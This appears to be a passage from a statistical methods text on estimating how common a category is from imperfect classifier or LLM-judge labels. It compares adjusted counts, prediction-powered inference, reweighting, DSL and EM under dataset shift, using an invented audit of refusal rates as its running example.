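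Another approach is to combine estimates from many thresholds. Forman's Median Sweep calculates an adjusted count at every threshold where J is above 1/4 and takes the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme estimates. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) modifies this method by fitting smooth curves to the scores of each class instead of using the jagged observed rates, taking the mean instead of the median, and replacing the cut-off of 1/4 with the value that minimises the variance.

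In simulations where the scores followed normal distributions with known parameters, Continuous Sweep beat Median Sweep in all 54 settings. When the researchers had to estimate the parameters, Continuous Sweep was the best of four sweep methods in 211 of 324 settings, and a version that kept the 1/4 cut-off was best in the rest. Median Sweep did better when the scores were strongly skewed and the fitted curves wrongly assumed a normal distribution. On 5,000 sets of real product reviews, Continuous Sweep was closer to the true prevalence than Median Sweep in 2,957. An older method that repeatedly re-estimates the prevalence did better than both.

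It's unclear how much of this would carry over to an audit of refusals. The simulated prevalences were 30%, 50% and 90%, and the simulated test sets had at most 1,000 items. The formula that Kloos and colleagues use to choose the cut-off also treats the error rates as known, so it minimises only the sampling error in the data being counted. With a million classified responses, that error is very small, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand labels. Estimates at different thresholds use the same labels, so averaging the estimates can't remove the errors they share.

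A simpler option uses the average score and needs no threshold. If refusals have a mean score of μ₁ and other responses a mean of μ₀, the mean for the whole dataset is s = θμ₁ + (1 − θ)μ₀, which gives

θ = (s − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

This method is the adjusted count with mean scores in place of flagging rates. For example, if the mean score were 0.80 for refusals and 0.05 for non-refusals, a dataset mean of 0.0759 would imply a refusal rate of 3.45%.

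*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) compares this averaging method with maximum likelihood, which uses the full distribution of scores and has the lowest variance possible in large samples. The comparison assumed normally distributed scores, unlimited training data, a true rate of 20% and 100 items to count. With a classifier that scored a random positive above a random negative 76% of the time, the standard deviation was 10.8 percentage points for averaging and 10.2 for maximum likelihood. With one that did so 98% of the time, the figures fell to 5.2 and 4.6. In this comparison, improving the classifier reduced the standard deviation far more than changing the estimator. All these methods need graded scores, which an LLM judge prompted for a yes or no doesn't give.

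### An applied case: how often reviewers agree

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the adjusted count in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to estimate how often two reviewers raise the same criticism. Their human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals gave them 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each pair matched. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 that matched (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 that didn't (a specificity of 0.968).

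| Pairs of criticisms from | Raw share that match | Adjusted share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the first figure and leaves the last almost unchanged, because this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel at a prevalence of about 20%. AI reviewers agree with each other about three and a half times as often as human reviewers do by the raw count, and about six times as often after the correction.

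Pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the raw share from all the pairs in those papers. They then drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the hand-labelled pairs, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This is a good way to include both sources of uncertainty, but it wouldn't have worked if the judge had made no false positives on the labelled pairs, because every draw would have given a specificity of exactly 1. Lang and Reiczigel's added counts avoid this problem.

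The estimate for human reviewers depends heavily on the number of false positives, which was three. With two, it would have been 4.6%, with four, 2.1%, and with six, it would have been negative. The team replaced negative estimates with zero, so the interval starts at zero.

The labelled pairs also differ from the pairs being counted. None of them compares two human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the error rates apply to such pairs. The labelled set also has more hard cases, where both criticisms concern the same part of the paper but don't match. These make up 27 of its 94 non-matching pairs (29%), compared with about 9% of non-matching pairs between human reviewers. If all three false positives came from the hard cases, the judge's false-positive rate on human pairs would be about 1%, and the adjusted share would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%. AI reviewers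 would still agree with each other much more often than humans do, but the ratio would return to about three and a half.

### Error rates known only within bounds

Sometimes an auditor knows only that the error rates lie within some range. The simplest approach is to calculate the adjusted count at the ends of those ranges. The result rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity. In the refusal example, suppose sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.96 and 0.98. The lowest possible rate is 0.02 / 0.91 = 2.2%, and the highest is 0.04 / 0.83 = 4.8%. This range is only as trustworthy as the bounds, and it gives no reason to prefer one value inside it over another.

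Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine bounds with hand labels. Their method searches for the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the observed data most probable, while keeping Se and Sp within their bounds. The quantity it maximises is

a log(θ·Se) + b log(θ(1 − Se)) + c log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + d log((1 − θ)Sp) + F log(p) + U log(1 − p)

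Here a and b are the numbers of hand-labelled refusals that the classifier flagged and missed, and c and d are the numbers of hand-labelled non-refusals that it flagged and did not flag. F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses without hand labels, and p is the flagged share implied by θ, Se and Sp. Unlike the adjusted count, this method also uses the share of refusals in the hand-labelled sample as direct evidence about θ, so that sample has to be random.

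The bounds limit how far the estimate can stray when labels are scarce, but they can also bias it. If they exclude the true error rates, more data won't remove that bias, so tight bounds help most in small samples and can do harm in large ones. Shen and colleagues show that a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equally small mistake in the sensitivity, which is 28 times as much in the refusal example.

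In their experiments, they used the hand labels to set the bounds, choosing the range that had a 75% probability of containing each error rate, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that didn't use bounds. Collecting roughly 10% more hand labels would have a similar effect. Applying the method separately to responses grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were few.

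Bounds calculated this way add no outside information, and Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels twice. The method might help more with bounds from another source, such as earlier audits with the same classifier, but they leave that kind of transfer to future work.

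## Combining the classifier with a random hand-labelled sample

The adjusted count uses hand labels only to measure the classifier's error rates. If the labels come from a random sample of the dataset, they also provide a direct estimate of how common refusals are. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels in both ways. In the invented refusal example, a refined version called PPI++ gives a margin of ±0.84 points from 1,000 labels, compared with ±1.26 for the adjusted count.

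### The difference estimator

Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and do the same for flagged and unflagged responses. The classifier's error on a response is the true label minus the flag, so a missed refusal scores +1, a false alarm scores −1 and a correct result scores 0. For any classifier and any dataset,

θ = p + average error

In the example, the average error is −2.55 points, and 6.0 − 2.55 = 3.45%.

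The auditor knows p and estimates the average error from the hand-labelled sample. If the classifier misses 3 refusals in a random sample of 1,000 and raises 29 false alarms, the estimated average error is (3 − 29)/1,000, or −2.6 percentage points. Adding this to a p of 6% gives an estimated rate of 3.4%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the classifier is or what pattern its errors follow, because the average error in a random sample equals, in expectation, the average error in the dataset. Even if the classifier flagged responses at random, the estimate would be right on average, though with a wide margin of error.

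*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula, which machine learning researchers introduced as PPI in 2023, is the difference estimator that the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976.

The guarantee requires that the sample be random and that the classifier work the same way on it as on the rest of the dataset. Mozer gives two ways the second condition can fail. A provider may update an LLM judge between the run on the sample and the run on everything else. Or the auditor may have trained the classifier on the same hand labels, so it makes unusually few errors on them and the correction is too small. A variant called Cross-PPI addresses this by training on part of the labels and measuring errors on the rest.

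An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. As *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) explains, PPI is more precise than the hand labels alone only when the classifier's errors vary less than the labels. In the example, the variance is 0.0318 for the errors and 0.0333 for the labels, so PPI narrows the margin only from ±1.13 points to ±1.10. A classifier that flagged 6% of responses at random would widen it to ±1.86.

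### How much weight to give the classifier

The difference estimator gains so little because it gives the flags too much weight. Suppose the random sample contains 70 flagged responses instead of the expected 60. The sample has 39 refusals, 35 of them flagged, and 35 false alarms. The hand labels alone give a rate of 3.9%, which is probably too high because the sample has too many flagged responses. The difference estimator subtracts one refusal for each of the 10 surplus flags and gets 2.9%. This subtracts too much, since only about half of flagged responses are refusals.

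Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that makes the correction smaller. If s is the share of refusals in the sample and pₛ is the share of the sample that the classifier flags, the estimate is

s + λ(p − pₛ)

A λ of 0 ignores the classifier, and a λ of 1 gives the difference estimator. The variance is lowest when λ is the covariance of the labels and flags divided by the variance of the flags. For yes-or-no labels, this is

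λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, λ is 0.0333 × 0.87 / 0.0564, or about 0.51. (The full formula also divides by one plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled responses, which makes no practical difference here.)

Subtracting the miss rate (0.4%) from the precision (51.7%) gives the same number, which is how many extra refusals to expect for each extra flagged response in the sample. Ten extra flags therefore mean about five extra refusals, and the estimate becomes 3.9 − 0.5 = 3.4%.

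When a classifier is useless, J is 0, so λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the hand labels. For a better classifier, the variance is that of the hand labels alone multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between flags and labels. In the example r² is 0.447, so 1,000 labels with the classifier give about the same precision as 1,800 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses such variance formulas to calculate the sample size needed for a given precision. Here, a margin of ±0.5 points would take about 2,800 hand labels with the classifier, compared with 5,100 without it.

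### Reweighting by the flag

Reweighting the sample by the flag, which survey statisticians call post-stratification, is a simpler way to get almost the same estimate. It uses the split-sample formula with the precision and miss rate from the random sample. In the sample with 70 flags, the precision is 35/70 and the miss rate is 4/930, so the estimate is 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.0043, or 3.40%.

PPI++, as Angelopoulos and colleagues implement it, gives 3.33% for the same sample. This differs from the reweighted estimate because PPI++ estimates λ using the covariance from the sample but the variance of the flags from all the data, which makes λ 0.57. Using the sample for both would make λ 0.50 and reproduce the reweighted estimate exactly. The difference disappears as the sample grows.

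In small samples, estimating λ can make PPI++ less precise than using the hand labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that their intervals always improve on those from hand labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only in large samples. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.03 with 1,000. The correlation in the refusal example is 0.67, so this is unlikely to be a problem for an auditor with 1,000 labels.

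With very few labels, the intervals can also be too narrow. On a protein dataset where the correlation was 0.81, PPI++ intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the rate introduces a small bias. By Mani and colleagues' formula, this bias would make the example's estimate about 0.05 points too low with 1,000 labels and 0.45 points too low with 100.

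To avoid bias from estimating and applying λ on the same labels, the recommended method is cross-fitting, which estimates λ on one half of the labels, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. For yes-or-no flags, reweighting is easier and also avoids this bias, as long as the sample contains both flagged and unflagged responses.

### Why the margins differ

With 1,000 hand labels, the methods compare as follows in the refusal example:

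| Method | Weight λ on the classifier | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count | 1.15 | ±1.26 |
| Hand labels alone | 0 | ±1.13 |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 1 | ±1.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | ±0.84 |
| Split sample, 500 and 500 | (different sample) | ±0.56 |

The adjusted count belongs to the same family as the other methods that use a random sample. If the auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from that sample, the adjusted count simplifies to s + (p − pₛ)/J, which is PPI++ with λ = 1/J. This estimator counts 10 surplus flags as 11.5 surplus refusals, and would change the unlucky sample's 3.9% to 2.7%.

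The extra variance grows with the square of the distance between λ and its best value. That distance is 0.64 for the adjusted count, 0.51 for the hand labels and 0.49 for the difference estimator, which gives the order in the table. The best λ is never above 1, the value the difference estimator uses. The adjusted count uses 1/J, which is never below 1 for a classifier that does better than chance. So the adjusted count can't be more precise than the difference estimator when both use the same random labels.

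The split sample has a smaller margin of error than PPI++ because it contains 500 flagged responses, while a random sample contains only about 60. With so few, uncertainty about the classifier's precision accounts for 81% of the variance of PPI++. If the split sample had 60 flagged and 940 unflagged responses, its margin would be ±0.84, the same as for PPI++.

PPI++ has one advantage over the even split: its random sample is more likely to include at least one missed refusal. About 3% of random samples of 1,000 include none, compared with 16% of even splits.

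### A direct comparison

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, a tool for finding the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. It uses the hand labels to estimate how often items with each judge output are truly positive, averages those frequencies over the dataset, and adds the average remaining error in the hand-labelled sample. With yes-or-no flags, the frequencies are the precision and the miss rate, and the average remaining error is zero, so the result is the reweighted estimate.

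The paper proves that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the same minimum variance. Maximum likelihood, the method to which Shen and colleagues added bounds, also reaches it. An auditor who has only flags and random labels therefore can't gain much by looking for a better formula.

The simulations used 2,000 items, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivities and specificities of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Simulated human labels covered 1%, 5% or 10% of the items, and each setting ran 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about 90% of the time or more. PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically produced intervals 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from these two methods.

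On the real votes from Chatbot Arena, where the adjusted count did so badly, the other methods gave much narrower 90% intervals. These are the average widths over 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count | 76–96 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 |

None of these intervals is narrower than the roughly 25 points that the hand labels alone would have given, because the judges were too weak to help. Even the best judges in the simulations would have narrowed the hand-label interval by only about a fifth. The classifier in the refusal example narrows the interval by about a quarter, even though refusals are rare there.

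A single λ may not be enough when the judge gives graded scores. In another simulation, the judge sorted items into three levels whose true average values could be unevenly spaced, such as 1, 2 and 9. All the corrected methods maintained their coverage, but estimating a separate average for each level gave narrower intervals than PPI++. An auditor with a five-level refusal score could reweight by level in the same way if each level had enough labels.

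### Comparing sources and running regressions

An auditor may also want to know which parts of a dataset contain the most refusals. Mozer warns against applying one overall correction to every part. Suppose the example's dataset comes equally from two sources, both with a true refusal rate of 3.45%. The classifier overstates the rate by 1.0 point in one source and by 4.1 points in the other. Subtracting the overall error of 2.55 points from both gives 1.9% and 5.0%, a false gap of 3.1 points. More labels won't shrink this gap, so each source needs its own correction, estimated from its own labels.

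This becomes impractical with many sources, or with a continuous variable such as prompt length. An auditor might then want to regress refusals on prompt length, topic and source together. Using the flags as the outcome would mix real differences with differences in the classifier's errors. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), a regression using labels that were 90% accurate gave nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

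Their solution is design-based supervised learning (DSL), which works in four steps:

1. Divide all the responses at random into several groups.
2. For each group, use the hand labels from the other groups to train a model that predicts the label from the flag and any other useful features. Call its prediction g.
3. Give each response a "pseudo-outcome". Without a hand label, this is g. With a hand label Y, it is g + (Y − g)/π, where π is the probability that the auditor would select the response for labelling.
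4. Run the regression with the pseudo-outcomes in place of the labels.

In the even split sample, the auditor labels 1 in 120 flagged responses. If g is the precision, 0.52, the pseudo-outcome for a flagged response is 0.52 if it has no hand label, about 58 if it is labelled a refusal, and about −62 if it is labelled a non-refusal. These values make no sense as labels for single responses, but they average out correctly because each labelled response represents 120 flagged ones. The average of all the pseudo-outcomes is the split-sample estimate of prevalence.

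As with PPI, a poor model g makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them in large samples. The auditor has to know π for every response, and π can't be zero for any of them.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using GPT-3 to label whether each was about the economy. They related the labels to three traits of the legislator who proposed the bill. The only methods with little bias and reliable confidence intervals were DSL and using just the hand labels. DSL's typical error was 14% smaller than with just the hand labels, and 31% smaller when GPT-3 was given better prompts.

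They also estimated prevalence in sets of about 500 texts, with 100 hand labels each. In a misinformation dataset, the LLM was right 77.6% of the time and its raw count was off by 9.0 points on average. DSL removed the bias and reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with hand labels alone to 4.3. For toxicity, the LLM was right only 56.6% of the time and its raw count was off by 34.8 points. DSL's typical error there was 4.9 points, about the same as the 5.0 with hand labels alone.

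Whether DSL is more accurate than PPI in regressions seems to depend on the data. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DSL had the smaller error on average, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both PPI and the hand labels alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why. They always used at least 200 expert labels because both methods were unstable with fewer.

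*LUCID* (2026), which applies DSL to steps in models' mathematical reasoning, also found the largest benefit when labels were scarce. With 200 expert labels, DSL's error in the regression coefficients was less than a seventh of the error from using the expert labels alone. The advantage disappeared by about 1,200 labels, and with roughly 2,900 to 17,000, using the expert labels alone worked slightly better.

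### Which method to use

For a single rate, an auditor who can run the classifier before choosing what to label should draw a split sample. The case for a random sample is stronger when the same labels have to measure several things. Suppose the auditor also wants the share of responses that hedge, and hedges are equally common among responses with and without a refusal flag. An even split of 1,000 labels would estimate that share about as well as 560 random labels, so its margin of error would be a third wider than that of a random sample of 1,000. The auditor can also reweight a random sample separately by a refusal flag, a hedge flag and a stance flag, even if the sample was labelled before the classifier existed.

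The hand labels alone are enough when the classifier is weak or there are only a few dozen labels. They are also easier to explain, and in the refusal example their margin of error was only 0.3 points wider than that of PPI++. DSL is the best choice for a regression, or when the chance of selection varied in a complicated but known way.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes combining three or more imperfect classifiers when nobody can supply reliable labels. The method infers the classifiers' error rates from their pattern of agreement. It assumes that their errors are independent after accounting for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. LLM judges may well violate this assumption, because they often make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin provide checks on the assumption and describe the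 method as a complement to hand labels.

The adjusted count makes poor use of random labels from the dataset being counted, and is best kept for cases where the auditor has only error rates from earlier work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that these rates can be reused for many counts if they stay the same, whereas PPI++ generally needs new labels for each count.

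## When error rates change from one dataset to another

Measuring a classifier's sensitivity and specificity takes hand labels, so an auditor who has done it once will want to reuse the figures on the next dataset. Suppose the auditor in the invented refusal example does this, and the classifier again flags 6.0% of the responses in the second dataset. If sensitivity is still 0.90 and specificity still 0.97, the adjusted count is 3.45%, as before.

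The specificity may well differ, though, because some non-refusals are harder to classify than others. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-refusals on ordinary topics and 11% of those on sensitive topics such as drugs or weapons, where helpful answers often come with warnings. In the original dataset, a fifth of the non-refusals are on sensitive topics, so the overall false-positive rate is 3% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%). The table shows the refusal rate that a flagged share of 6.0% would imply with other mixes of topics, if the sensitivity stayed at 0.90.

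| Non-refusals on sensitive topics | Specificity | True refusal rate when 6.0% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 3.45% |
| 40% | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0% |

An auditor who kept using the old specificity would report 3.45% in every row, including the last, where the dataset contains no refusals.

### Three kinds of shift

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies distribution shifts by what changes between the labelled data and the data being counted.

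**Prevalence shift** (also called prior probability shift) changes only how common the category is. Deleting half the refusals from the example's dataset at random would leave refusals similar to the original ones and would not affect the other responses. Sensitivity is an average over refusals and specificity an average over non-refusals, so neither would change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives a medical example in which the labelled data come from a study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people and the target is the general population. The texts can also change somewhat without affecting sensitivity or specificity, as long as the classifier's scores keep the same distribution within each true class.

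Under **covariate shift**, the two datasets contain different kinds of text, but any particular text would get the same label in both. Examples are the table of sensitive topics and a stance classifier tested on news articles and then run on web pages. Sensitivity and specificity usually change because they are averages over texts, and the mix of texts differs between the datasets.

**Concept shift** is a change in what the label means. If the old labellers treated clarifying questions as non-refusals and the new audit counts them as refusals, the old error rates apply to a different category. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of counting local news stories, where "local" depends on the newspaper's location.

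Real datasets often combine these shifts. González and colleagues describe biologists who count plankton in broad groups of species. A group often becomes more common because a single species in it does, which also changes the mix within the group. Refusals could behave the same way. Suppose 80% of the example's refusals use stock phrases, which the classifier catches 98% of the time, and 20% are indirect, which it catches 58% of the time. That gives the overall sensitivity of 0.90. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the sensitivity would be 0.78, and a flagged share of 6.0% would mean a refusal rate of 4.0%. An auditor who could count the two types separately would face only a prevalence shift, because the classifier's error rate for each type stays the same.

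### What each estimator assumes

Shift isn't a problem for any method that uses hand labels from a random sample of the dataset being counted. It matters when the labels come from another dataset. Lee and colleagues list what must be the same in both datasets for each estimator to work with borrowed labels. The last column below applies their list to the refusal example, using labels from the original dataset. The classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new dataset, where the true refusal rate is 10%, so it flags 11.7% of that dataset.

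| Estimator | What has to match | Estimate when the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | nothing, but the classifier's errors have to cancel out | 11.7% |
| Share of refusals in the old labels | prevalence | 3.45% |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | average error | 9.1% |
| Reweighting by the flag | precision and miss rate | 6.4% |
| Adjusted count | sensitivity and specificity | 10.0% |

PPI++ would also give 6.4% with the old labels and weight. So the methods that made the best use of random labels from the same dataset do worse here than the adjusted count, and two of them do worse than the raw count.

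Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. Their judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true rate in the data being counted was 50%. They varied the true rate among the 200 hand-labelled items from 25% to 75% and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Only the adjusted count was unbiased in every setting. When the true rate among the labelled items is 25%, the formulas give about 40% for the difference estimator and about 32% for the reweighted estimate.

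The simulation held sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it shows that the adjusted count works when the assumption that they stay the same is true. Lee and colleagues defend that assumption by pointing out that auditors normally use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. But the same judge can make different errors on different text, and they acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt may affect these errors. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the count within each group, and combining the results.

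Damke and Hüllermeier instead reweight the labelled items, giving more weight to kinds of text that are more common in the new dataset. Suppose sensitive topics go from 20% of non-refusals to 40%. Each labelled non-refusal on a sensitive topic then counts double, and each ordinary one counts three-quarters. The false-positive rate becomes 0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 1% = 5%, which is correct for the new dataset. They apply the method to networks, where they have to estimate the weights from how close the labelled items are to the new ones. An auditor who knows the topic of each prompt can find the weights more easily. Neither approach helps with a kind of text missing from the labelled sample.

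### Why calibrated scores stop being calibrated

A calibrated score equals the frequency of the category among items with that score. For example, 30% of the responses that score 0.3 are refusals. The average score over a dataset then equals the prevalence, so no correction seems necessary.

This fails when the prevalence changes, as in the refusal example. A yes-or-no flag is a score with two levels, so the calibrated score is 0.517 for a flagged response (the precision) and 0.0037 for an unflagged one (the miss rate). The classifier is 30 times as likely to flag a refusal as a non-refusal (0.90 / 0.03). The original dataset has 28 non-refusals for every refusal, so the odds that a flagged response is a refusal are 30 to 28, a probability of 52%. If 10% of responses are refusals, there are only 9 non-refusals for each one, and the odds are 30 to 9, a probability of 77%. The score of 0.517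 is then much too low, even though the classifier and the kind of text haven't changed. González and colleagues point out that a classifier can't in general be calibrated on two datasets that differ in prevalence.

Covariate shift has the opposite effect. If each text keeps its label, scores that were calibrated for each kind of text stay calibrated, and their average gives the new prevalence. But a classifier can be calibrated overall only because its errors on recipes cancel its errors on weapons questions, and its average score can then be wrong when the mix of texts changes.

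### Updating the scores with the EM method

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to update the scores in 2002, using expectation maximisation (EM), a general technique that alternates between estimating hidden labels and estimating the quantities that depend on them. The auditor needs scores that were calibrated on the labelled data, and the prevalence there, θ₀. The method then goes as follows:

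1. Set the current estimate θ to θ₀.
2. Convert each original score s to odds, s/(1 − s), and multiply by [θ/(1 − θ)] / [θ₀/(1 − θ₀)]. Convert the result back to a probability.
3. Average these new probabilities over the whole dataset. The average is the new θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ stops changing.

In the dataset with 10% refusals, the classifier flags 11.7% of responses. On the first pass the multiplier is 1, so the average is 0.117 × 0.517 + 0.883 × 0.0037, or 6.4%. On the second pass, the higher θ multiplies the odds by 1.9, which raises the score to 0.67 for flagged responses and 0.007 for unflagged ones. The average rises to 8.5%. Further passes give 9.4%, 9.8%, 9.9% and 10.0%, where the average settles.

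With yes-or-no flags, EM is slower than the adjusted count and gives the same estimate, except that it approaches zero where the adjusted count would be negative. It is more useful when the classifier gives graded scores, because it uses the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.95. Igiraneza and colleagues tested EM with recalibrated scores on simulated data, and its intervals were the second narrowest, after those of their own Bayesian method. On several real datasets, its estimates were closer to the truth than the Bayesian method's.

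But EM depends heavily on the calibration. If the classifier gave flagged responses a score of 0.65 instead of 0.517, EM would settle at 11.3% instead of 10.0%. Igiraneza and colleagues' method avoids this problem by sorting the scores into bins that each hold the same number of labelled items, so only the order of the scores matters. When they deliberately inflated all the scores, the method's results didn't get worse.

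More seriously, EM assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and it gives no warning when something else has. In the dataset where 40% of non-refusals are on sensitive topics, the classifier flags 6.0% and the true refusal rate is 1.2%. EM starts at 3.45%, which is also the average of the old scores, so it stops on the first pass and reports that figure.

### How the methods did under other kinds of shift

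González and colleagues tested these methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression on word frequencies) on 5,000 reviews to recognise positive ones, then estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of 500. They used 10 training sets per combination of settings, with 50 test samples for each training set. The table gives the average error in percentage points when half the training reviews were positive.

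| What differed in the test data | Raw count | Adjusted count | Average score | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 75% positive instead of 50% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 75% positive, and the share of books 50 points higher | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Books only, after training on electronics only | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Books only after electronics only, and 75% positive | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

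Correcting the count worked very well when only the prevalence changed, and it still helped when the product mix also changed moderately. But when the data changed from electronics to books and the prevalence stayed the same, the corrections made the estimates worse, and EM's error was almost twice that of the raw count. Averaging the scores did best in that case, as the theory of covariate shift predicts. No method worked well when the prevalence and the product mix both changed a lot.

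The adjusted count also occasionally had very large errors under pure prevalence shift. These came from training sets in which only 2% of the reviews belonged to one class, which left too few examples to estimate one of the error rates. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the estimated J was below 0.05.

Another experiment imitated the plankton problem by changing the prevalence only through the number of positive book reviews. Compared with a pure prevalence shift, the correcting methods did worse, while the raw count and the average score did better. The classifier recognised positive book reviews more easily than positive electronics reviews because it had trained on twice as many of them. As the number of positive book reviews grew, this happened to offset part of the classifier's usual tendency to understate an increase, but an auditor couldn't count on that coincidence.

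González and colleagues produced concept shift by changing the number of stars a review needed to count as "positive" between training and testing. Every method got worse as the two definitions moved apart, as expected, because the unlabelled reviews contain no evidence that the definition has changed. They also conclude that there's no general way to tell which kind of shift has occurred, and therefore no safe way to choose a method suited to it.

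These errors may be a different size for refusals. The positive share in the table was at least 50%. Also, a classifier trained on one set of reviews tends to reproduce that set's prevalence, whereas an LLM judge working from a written prompt has no such training set. The direction of the result seems more general, in that correcting a count with error rates from another dataset can make it worse when the text has changed.

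### Comparing two generators with one set of error rates

Auditors often compare datasets produced by two models, and one model's writing may be easier for the judge to grade. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions with written reasoning. A judge received the reasoning without the final answer and graded whether it led to the correct one. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy.

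The study set aside a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors. For the adjusted count with shared rates, it used labels for Qwen's answers only and applied the resulting error rates to both models. This imitates an auditor who has labels for an established model and none for its new competitor. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
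|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw count | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, shared rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted count, separate rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

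Gemma 3 was actually the better model. The raw count put it well behind, and correcting with shared error rates put it much further behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but it overstated the gap by about 10 points, and its interval also missed the true value. These results come from a single random split of the questions, so some of the remaining error may be due to chance differences between the two parts.

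The judge was very poor at this task. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, mainly because it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. Refusal detectors usually do far better, so biology is best treated as an extreme case. Using shared rates with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same kind of error, with an estimated difference of −21.8 points.

### Why a mismatch grows

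Call the dataset being counted A and the dataset that supplied the error rates B. With B's error rates, a true rate of θ should produce a flagged share of

θ·Se_B + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_B)

The classifier actually has A's error rates, so the flagged share differs from this by

θ(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ)(Sp_A − Sp_B)

The adjusted count treats this difference as if it came from real members of the category, and divides it by J to convert flags into members. The error in the corrected rate is therefore

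[ θ(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ)(Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B

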